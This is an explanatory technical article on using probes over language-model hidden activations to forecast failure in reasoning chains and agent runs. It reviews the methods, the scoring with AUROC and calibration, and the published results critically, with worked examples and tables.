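# Probing hidden activations to forecast whether a reasoning chain or agent run will fail

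## What is a probe on hidden activations, and what does it forecast?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Researchers train probes to detect many things, including whether a model will fail at a task. While the model is still working, the probe estimates the chance that it will end with a wrong answer or leave the task unfinished. Most of the work on forecasting failure this way dates from 2025 and 2026.

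The motive is mostly to avoid wasting time and computation on runs that will fail. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it commits to an answer, and an AI agent can take dozens of actions before anyone finds out whether it succeeded. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. With an early warning, an operator could stop a failing run, restart it or call in a person. Activations are a convenient basis for that warning because the model computes them anyway, so reading them takes very little extra computation. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so nearly all of the research uses open-weight models.

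### Hidden states, reasoning chains and agent runs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time. At each step, it processes all the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and appends it. The processing runs through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. That vector is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Laguna-XS.2, one of the open models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed, has 40 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, or about 80,000 numbers per token. Each token's hidden state draws on the tokens before it, so the latest token's hidden state can carry information about the whole text so far, but it may not carry the information a monitor needs.

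An attempt is one try by a model at one task. In mathematics or logic, the attempt is usually a reasoning chain, the text in which the model works towards its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that a chain often reaches several intermediate answers, and that words like "wait" or "alternatively" mark where the model tries another approach. When they split chains at such words, the pieces averaged roughly 1,200 to 1,800 tokens on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

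An agent run is an attempt in which the model acts on something outside itself. In each turn, or round, the model receives an observation and writes an action, which leads to a new observation. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent searches, clicks on products and finally buys something, and the run succeeds if the purchase matches the request.

The part of an attempt that exists so far is its prefix. A live monitor can use the prefix and nothing else.

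### Building a probe

Training a probe starts with attempts whose outcomes somebody has checked. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs for each combination of three small open models and two environments. For the crafting game TextCraft, they ran 100 tasks eight times each. Each run is labeled 1 for failure or 0 for success, and every prefix (the run up to a given round) inherits that label. This labeling is crude because if a run goes wrong in round 14, the hidden state from round 1 is also labeled a failure, although nothing may have been wrong at that point.

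Next comes the choice of what to save from each prefix. Ruan and colleagues kept one vector per round, the hidden state at the final token of the action that the model had just written. They then fitted a logistic regression, the standard linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, usually after rescaling each of its numbers to a common range. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z = w·h + b into a probability. For example, z = 0 gives 0.5, and z = 2 gives about 0.88. Training finds the w and b that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to what happened. A probe with thousands of weights could memorise a training set of only a few hundred runs, so researchers add a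 second penalty on large weights.

The test has to use tasks that the probe was not trained on. Hidden states from one chain closely resemble each other, and eight runs share each task, so with a random split a probe could score well by recognising a familiar task and predicting its usual outcome. Ruan et al. and Esfandyaridoulabi et al. both keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same formula and precaution to predict a different outcome: whether transplanting a hidden state from a reasoning chain into a run without reasoning corrects the answer.

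Some researchers replace the linear map with a small neural network. Zhang and colleagues put one hidden layer between the activations and the output, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features and not just to their weighted sum. They searched over probe sizes and favored the smallest of the ten best. Many of the selected probes had no hidden layer, so a linear probe was enough in those cases.

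A linear probe isn't always enough. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed the open model GPT-OSS-20B just before it began to write. At the model's highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 (a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and a network with 256 hidden units reached 0.76. But when the target was the model's success rate over repeated samples, the network did much worse than the linear probe, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. Extra capacity can therefore help or hurt, and it also makes the score harder to interpret. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept their probes linear for this reason, so that a good score would reflect what is in the hidden state rather than additional computation by the probe.

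A probe can also read many tokens at once. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance when predicting a model's final answer from partway through its reasoning chain. Attention probes, which pool many tokens using learned weights, succeeded on the same task. So a failed single-token probe does not show that the information is missing from the activations.

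Researchers mostly choose which layer and token to read by trial and error. Ruan and colleagues tested the layers and chose a different one for each model (layer 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 28 in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and 14 in Llama-3.2-3B) before they evaluated any rule for stopping runs. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each layer with each of the last few tokens of the prompt, kept the best pair on validation data, and ran the final test once. They needed separate data for this choice because the best of 40 layers on the test data will look good partly by luck. The usual token is the last one of a step or an action, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, report that for about half of their chains, the position they read for the final step was actually in an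 earlier step.

### Where the method came from

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fit a separate linear classifier at every layer of image-recognition networks to measure how useful that layer's features were for telling the classes apart. The classifiers did not influence the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% near the input to 31% at the deepest layer they measured.

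Later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models at the AI company Anthropic to forecast their own success. The models output "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. They attached an extra output to the model and retrained the entire model along with it, so this was not yet a probe in the strict sense. They also noted a problem that still affects the field, which is that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself.

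Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier with three hidden layers on a language model's activations, without changing the model itself. They used 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, training on five topics and testing on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. For OPT-6.7b, accuracy was 71% using the 20th of 32 layers and 64% using the last, consistent with their guess that the last layer mainly handles predicting the next token. A later study, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), tested the same classifier on reworked versions of such statements and concluded that LLMs' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

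### The quantity a probe forecasts

A failure forecast predicts how an unfinished attempt will end, whereas a true-or-false detector judges a finished sentence. Let s_t be the prefix after step t, and let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The target is P(Y = 0 | s_t), the probability of failure given the prefix.

This target is the probability of failure, 1 − V_t. The continuation value, V_t = P(Y = 1 | s_t), is the probability that the same model, resuming from the prefix with the same settings, succeeds. Researchers measure V_t directly by having the model continue from a prefix many times and counting the successes. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did this with failed chains by Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, cutting each chain at ten evenly spaced points and sampling 16 continuations from each point. In the chains it plots, the success rate is high at the early cuts, then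 drops sharply and stays low.

Those chains had all failed, but most continuations from the early cuts could still reach the right answer. If 12 of the 16 continuations from some cut succeed, the estimate of V_t is 0.75, and an ideal forecaster would put the chance of failure at 0.25, even though the original chain failed. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so two attempts with an identical prefix can end differently. A forecaster limited to the prefix can't tell which of them will fail, even with full access to the activations.

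Measuring a prefix's continuation value directly requires running several continuations, and the estimate is still noisy. Subhnil and colleagues used 8 or 16 continuations per prefix, and calculate that when the true value is near 0.1, an estimate from 8 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, as large as the value itself. They also prove a result for training on final labels, which require only one attempt each. If every prefix inherits its attempt's final label and training uses a loss such as cross-entropy, the best possible probe outputs the average continuation value of all prefixes that share the same hidden state. This average can be wrong for individual prefixes. For example, if prefixes with values of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally common and leave identical hidden states, the best output for both is 0.6. Long attempts also weigh more in the average because they contribute more prefixes.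 A real probe, trained on limited data, falls short of the best possible one.

Papers on probes mix several targets that are easy to confuse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model knows an answer, whether a statement is true, whether a chain of thought will succeed, and whether an intermediate answer is right. Zhang and colleagues test both judging and forecasting. In their main set-up, the probe judges an intermediate answer from the hidden state after the model has written it. In another experiment, the probe reads hidden states from earlier paragraphs, before the answer appears, and forecasts whether that intermediate answer will be right, but not whether the chain's final answer will be.

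High accuracy at spotting false statements is weak evidence that a probe can forecast failure, because an agent may write nothing false and still run out of turns, and a chain may contain a false line that the model later corrects. Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a linear probe tests whether the hidden states represent something, regardless of whether the model uses it to produce its output.

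### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a probe gives three failed attempts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives two successful attempts 0.7 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both successes' scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.3 are higher only than the 0.2. So four of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 4/6, or 0.67. A tie would count as half. It matters a great deal whether the paired attempts come from different tasks, as in pooled AUROC, or from the same model's tries at the same task, as in within-task AUROC.

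AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.67 even though the predicted probabilities change. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the attempts to which a calibrated probe gives a 70% chance of failure, about 70% should fail. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, taking the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error, and 0 is ideal.

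The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. The five original scores give a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the constant probe. Halving them raises the Brier score to 0.33.

In real data too, a model can rank questions well but be poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, Kadavath and colleagues' largest model ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.19. When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the AUROC rose only to 0.99, while the Brier score fell to 0.04. Researchers often repair calibration by fitting a simple rescaling of the scores on held-out data. The usual forms of rescaling don't change the ranking, so they can't fix a probe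 that ranks badly.

### Lead time and the rival estimates

A forecast that arrives with the final answer has little value for a live monitor. Lead time is how much of the attempt remains when the forecast becomes usable, measured in tokens, turns or share of total computation. If an agent would run for 20 rounds and the warning comes after round 2, the lead time is 18 rounds. Ruan and colleagues measure it as the inference computation for the full run minus the computation used up to the current round. Short runs limit how much computation any monitor can save, and more than a third of the runs in Ruan and colleagues' data ended within two rounds.

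Lead time is also easy to overstate. A result such as "accurate a quarter of the way through" is hard to apply during a run, because nobody knows where the quarter point is until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore place their checkpoints at fixed numbers of turns, which a live monitor can count.

A probe also has to compete with output-based confidence, which is estimated from what the model emits. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write the words it did, though Azaria and Mitchell caution that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Agreement among samples is the share of independent attempts that reach the same answer, so measuring it requires running the model several times.

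## Can failure be predicted before the model writes anything?

A model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first token, so a probe can make its earliest forecast from the hidden states at that point. *Knowing Before Saying* reports that a probe could already predict well at this stage whether a chain of thought would succeed. Similar probes do better than chance on trivia and code. It is less clear how much these probes improve on predictions based on the question's wording alone.

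These probes usually read the last tokens of the prompt. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, probed every token of multiple-choice questions to predict which answer the model would choose. Probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, but accuracy jumped near the final tokens.

### Mathematics problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues probed seven open models, ranging in size from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-OSS-20B. The math problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder problems, with 5,000 in the test set) and the American competitions AMC and AIME. Each model answered each problem several times. GPT-OSS-20B, which takes a lot of compute to run, gave five answers, and the Qwen models gave up to 50.

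The researchers turned these answers into several labels. The success rate is the share of answers that are right. The majority label shows whether the most common of five answers is right. The researchers also tested greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so produces only one answer.

Two baseline predictors were trained on the text of the prompts, without the activations. One uses only the number of words. The other uses TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts. If a probe can't beat these baselines, its score is weak evidence about the model's internals.

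For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under greedy decoding, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.84 over MATH, GSM8K and AIME-2025, against 0.64 for the weighted word count. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, and this model solved two of them, so the results on the larger tests are more trustworthy. On MATH the probe reached 0.84, the weighted word count 0.76 and prompt length 0.70. On GSM8K the figures were 0.76, 0.58 and 0.66. The activations therefore improve the forecast, but on MATH a predictor that only counts words achieves most of the probe's improvement over chance.

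### Does the signal fade as models reason for longer?

When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's average AUROC for the majority label fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read from the prompt's activations. As mentioned earlier, a small neural network did better at high effort, which they take as a sign that the information is present but no longer linear. The separate test sets make both conclusions look much weaker:

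| Test set | Linear probe, low effort | Linear probe, high effort | Small network, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME-2025 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

On MATH, the source of the accuracy figures, the linear probe did not get worse. About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME-2025. At high effort the model solved 28 of those 30 problems, so the AUROC is based on 56 pairs of one failure and one success, of which the probe ordered 21 correctly. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.5. The small network's advantage depends on the same two failures, and the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

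The evidence for a decline is better on AMC, which has 2,975 test problems and isn't part of the average. The linear probe's score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the weighted word count's score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63. At high effort the model solves 84% of these problems, up from 60%, and the remaining failures may depend less on the question. That would make any predictor limited to the prompt less accurate, whatever happens inside the model.

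The probe also scored lower on the reasoning model in a comparison of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. On MATH, it reached 0.84 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 0.74 for a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning probably weakens the signal in some models, but the drop from 0.78 to 0.64 is a poor estimate of how much.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

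The AMC problems come with a human difficulty score, so they can help show whether a probe detects only a problem's general difficulty. The score uses item response theory, which infers a problem's difficulty from which students solved it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of linear probes to predict this score and another to predict the model's own success rate. They compared predictions with true values using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

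The probes predicted human difficulty much better than the model's success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. Part of the difference may come from noise in the success rates, since five answers per problem allow only six possible values. Noise can't be the whole reason, because the correlation was still only 0.64 at best for the Qwen models, which gave far more answers. Much of the human difficulty score can also be predicted from a problem's wording, since the weighted word count predicted it with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74.

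Difficulty for the model and difficulty for humans seem to be distinct. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose, the correlation between predicted model difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every effort level, the probe also predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty score did, which a probe that had learned only human difficulty should not be able to do. The length of the reasoning chain is a less reliable predictor of failure, because the model writes more on problems that people find hard, including many that it can solve.

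Training a model for reasoning doesn't appear to make it easier to read from its activations how hard a problem is for humans. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used linear probes on the final prompt token and found no advantage for reasoning models over comparable models without that training.

### Code

The case for activations is weaker on programming. Lugoloobi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.90 for the 7B version, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the weighted word count. For the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen-7B, the word count did better than the probe, at 0.83 to 0.81. The vocabulary of a programming problem is evidently a good predictor of whether these models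 can solve it.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first program would pass on 444 LiveCodeBench problems. The probe scored 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. It still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state, so length does not fully explain the probe's score. But Di Cicco did not test a predictor based on words, which is harder to beat than one based on length.

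### From trivia to other questions

If a probe has only learned which words go with failure in its training set, it should do badly on different questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. They average the hidden states of all questions the model answers correctly, do the same for the questions it gets wrong, and subtract:

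w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The score of a new question, (h − μ)·w / |w|, measures how far its hidden state h lies towards the "correct" side of μ, the midpoint between the two averages. The researchers trained this probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it to five other sets without retraining. For comparison, they trained logistic regression on text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the question alone. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

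| Test set | Typical task | Activation probe | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Cities | name a city's country | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Notable People | give a birth year | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Medals | name an Olympic winner | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | add 5 and 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | solve a word problem | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

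On TriviaQA, the text embedding did slightly better than the activation probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible classifier on the same embeddings beat the probe for all six. On most of the unfamiliar sets, the activation probe did better, often by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own knowledge that the text doesn't. The probe may be measuring how familiar the subject of the question is. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers on birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and scores tended to be very low when models answered "I don't know".

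The probe trained on trivia does not transfer to GSM8K. It worked well on simple sums, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that its performance on GSM8K stayed near chance however many TriviaQA questions they used for training. When they trained on GSM8K instead, classification accuracy rose from about 50% to between 65% and 67%. The activations therefore carry some signal about success on GSM8K, but in a different direction from the one for facts.

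Probes transfer better within mathematics. In experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, probes trained on MATH scored 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for every model and effort setting except the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen-7B, where they scored 0.52. One plausible explanation for the gap between facts and word problems is that a model has mostly recalled a fact, or failed to, by the end of the prompt, while solving a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

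### Forecasting only when the probe is confident

Even a mediocre probe can be useful if it gives a forecast only when it is likely to be right. Ashok and May did this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to set limits on error. They trained linear probes on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the final prompt token. On validation data, they looked for the lowest cutoff q at which the probe was right in at least 90% of the cases where its highest probability was q or more. At test time, the probe gives a forecast if its highest probability reaches q. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

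They mainly used the probe to save computation. It predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning, and if it was confident, the system returned that answer and skipped the reasoning. Over 27 text-classification datasets, this cut inference computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The probe could also forecast refusals. It was confident on 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, and more than 90% of those forecasts were right.

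Other behaviors were harder to forecast. When the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the probe's accuracy in forecasting format errors dropped as low as 84% on one dataset, and on another the probe never reached the cutoff. The 90% target is met on validation data, so the probe can miss it on new prompts. Conformal guarantees also assume that new prompts resemble the validation set.

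Ashok and May's probes failed most clearly at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, with accuracy close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe can only use knowledge already in the activations, so it can't flag an error that the model would need outside information to recognise.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that probes of the same kind did predict errors on trivia and mathematics. The question format may partly explain the difference. Models often guess correctly by luck when there are only a few options, which makes the labels noisier, and Moreno Cencerrado et al. avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. Ashok and May's model also reasoned before answering, and they found probes slightly less accurate on prompts that led to longer outputs. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

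### The limit of a forecast from the prompt

Before the model writes its first token, all attempts at the same problem have identical hidden states, so any probe must give them the same score. At best, that score is the model's failure rate on the problem, 1 − V_0, where V_0 is the continuation value of an empty prefix.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers per question and trained a probe to predict the share that were wrong. Most earlier probes of this kind learned from one greedy answer per question, which can be misleading. If the model's most likely answer is right but has a probability of only 10%, and the other 90% is spread over many different wrong answers, the greedy label is "correct" even though nine out of ten sampled answers will be wrong. On SQuAD, a question-answering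 benchmark, training on the share of wrong answers improved AUROC for all five models tested, with the largest gain for Gemma-4-E2B, from 0.73 to 0.78.

They also compared probes applied before and after the model generated its answer, and found that waiting for the answer helped on some short-answer tasks but not on others. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, their best probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.59 before generation and 0.73 after. On SQuAD, the scores for the same model were closer, at 0.80 before and 0.83 after. On Natural Questions, the best probe for Qwen3.5-9B scored higher before generation (0.82) than after (0.77).

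A probe can score very well without any information about the individual attempt. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, a probe that outputs each task's true success rate would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its within-task AUROC would be exactly 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) proves that the within-task AUROC is 0.5 for every score that depends only on the task and the model.

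Greedy decoding is a partial exception because the model gives only one answer to each prompt, so a forecast for the task is also a forecast for the attempt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used greedy decoding. Agents and reasoning models usually sample their tokens, so a failure forecast based on the prompt means only that the model often fails at the task. It can't help in choosing between two runs of the same task that have already started.

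### Choosing a model by predicted success

Such a warning can still help to decide which model should attempt the task. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that chose among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. Each option had its own probe. For every problem the router picked the option with the highest value of

p_i − λc_i

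where p_i is the predicted chance of success, c_i is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0% right for $40.00. With λ at 0.1, the router got 92.1% right for $12.56, including the cost of running the prompt through every candidate, which is where the headline saving of up to 70% comes from. With λ at 0, which removes cost from the routing decision, the router got 93.1% right for $26.18, better than any single option.

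The 70% saving depends heavily on the comparison with the most expensive option. Running GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on every problem would have cost $11.78 and reached 91.4%, a similar saving without a probe and a loss of 0.6 percentage points. On GSM8K, the router matched the 94.5% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but cost slightly more, $0.47 against $0.43. On AIME-2025, it matched the best option's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74, though on only 30 problems. A simpler scheme used the small Qwen model unless its predicted chance of success was too low, in which case it used GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. This matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17% lower cost, which is probably a fairer measure of what the probe contributes.

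With perfect knowledge of which options would succeed on each problem, a router could have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44. Better probes could close part of that gap, but not all of it, because success also depends on how the sampled answers happen to turn out, which no probe can determine from the prompt.

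## How early in a reasoning chain can a probe predict the outcome?

Several published accuracy curves are about as high at the start of the reasoning chain as they ever get, and where accuracy does rise, much of the rise comes just before the answer. Most of the curves don't show the steady improvement one would expect, given that hidden states can reflect how a particular attempt is going once the model starts writing. The results also depend heavily on where researchers read the hidden state, which outcome they predict and how many tokens they let the model write.

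### The first few tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested how early a probe can predict the outcome of a reasoning chain. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote one chain, using greedy decoding, for each of 1,500 problems from MATH, half of them easy (levels 1 and 2 of 5) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). At ten positions between the 4th and the 512th token, David pooled the last-layer hidden states of the latest four tokens, compressed them to at most 128 numbers and fitted a logistic regression.

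After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. Its AUROC stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred tokens. A baseline that used prefix length and next-token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, reached a best AUROC of 0.59, at eight tokens. This baseline is easy to beat because all prefixes cut at the eighth token have the same length, so only the entropy can distinguish them.

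Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the score of 0.84 is best understood as a forecast from the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues got the same score on MATH by probing a smaller Qwen model before it generated its first token.

A predictor that knew only whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half would have an AUROC of 0.77, since Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At four tokens, the probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it picked up more than which half a problem came from. By 32 tokens the scores were 0.84 and 0.76. The scores for easy problems are rough, since David tested on a fifth of the data, which would include only about 22 easy problems that the model failed.

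In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a model without special reasoning training. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems, a probe scored 0.79 after the first reasoning step and 0.80 at the end of the chain, while a classifier given only the text of the first step scored 0.59. But the comparison between the first step and the end used only 89 chains, and the 95% confidence interval for the probe's first-step score runs from 0.63 to 0.84. A probe on a version of Qwen-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a lower first-step score of 0.69.

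The curves in Yuan and colleagues' study also differed between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the average probe scores of wrong and right chains was widest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the chain, as one would expect if the probe were responding to accumulating errors. With so few chains, it is hard to know whether the models really differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that, once difficulty is taken into account, early hidden states add little across questions, although they still help to separate two answers to the same question.

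### From the prompt to the last token

*Knowing Before Saying* tracks how well the outcome can be forecast throughout the chain. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of them a reasoning model, solved problems from three sets: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-K12 (Chinese school exams) and Olympiad (competition mathematics). Each model wrote one chain per problem, again with greedy decoding. For each combination of model and problem set, the researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong chains, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, so guessing is 50% accurate. Before this balancing, Llama had solved only 22% of the Olympiad problems.

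The probe, a small network with three hidden layers, received the latest token's hidden state before the chain began and after each tenth of it. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on BERT, an older and much smaller language model that received the same text but none of the activations. The table shows both accuracies, in percent, for four of the six combinations of model and problem set.

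| Model and problems | Predictor | Before first token | 10% | 50% | 90% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Olympiad | Probe | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| | BERT | 69.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Cn-K12 | Probe | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| | BERT | 66.2 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama, AQuA | Probe | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| | BERT | 53.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
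| Mistral, AQuA | Probe | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| | BERT | 60.1 | 57.8 | 63.7 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Before Llama generated its first token, the probe's accuracy ranged from 60% on AQuA to 76.4% on Olympiad problems, where it then stayed flat. The standard error with 1,000 test problems is about 1.4 percentage points, so small changes along the curve mean little. On AQuA, accuracy for Llama rose by more than nine points, mostly in the last fifth of the chain. For Mistral, the jump came even later, with accuracy rising from 67.4% nine-tenths of the way through the chain to 80.2% at the end. Most of the improvement on AQuA therefore came too late to be of much use to a monitor.

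Before generation, BERT was less accurate than the probe on all six combinations, which suggests that the activations contain information that BERT could not get from the text. But from 60% to 90% of the way through Mistral's AQuA chains, BERT was slightly more accurate than the probe. The researchers noticed that when Mistral's answer was wrong, its chain often included remarks that the question or the answer options seemed to be mistaken, and BERT could learn to detect such remarks.

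The drop to near chance at 10% on AQuA is odd, because the model still has the whole question in its context. The latest token's hidden state may not always include the information that was in the last prompt token's state. The choice of layer may also contribute, because the researchers seem to have picked it by accuracy on the test problems before generation, which would slightly favour the scores in the first column.

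The flat Olympiad curve means that the probe forecasts the outcome as well at the start of a chain as at the end, even though the model's answer is often still unsettled midway. When the researchers interrupted Llama halfway through the Olympiad chains and asked for its answer at once, only 28 of 100 answers matched the one it gave when allowed to continue. The simplest explanation is that the probe detects from the start which problems are likely to go wrong, and the reasoning adds little information.

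### Forecasting the next intermediate answer

Zhang and colleagues predicted a different outcome, whether each intermediate answer in a chain is correct, so their curve is hard to compare with the others. They split each chain at words like "wait", then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract any intermediate answer from each piece and compare it with the correct answer. They merged pieces without an answer into a neighboring piece that had one. The probe read the last layer's activations at the last token of each piece.

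For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. The highest scores, above 0.9, came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen version on AIME, but that test set contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. Calibration was generally good, with expected calibration errors between 0.01 and 0.14.

This signal was stronger in the reasoning model, whereas forecasts from the prompt were often worse for reasoning models. The same kind of probe did much worse on the final answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Models may get better at judging an answer that is already written when they learn to check their own work.

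All those scores are for answers the model has already written. To see how early the signal appears, Zhang and colleagues trained another probe on the ends of earlier paragraphs, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79%, close to the answer. It was 14 points lower at 10% of the way to the answer, 10 points lower at 50% and 5 points lower at 95%, so more than a third of the 14-point gain came in the last 5%.

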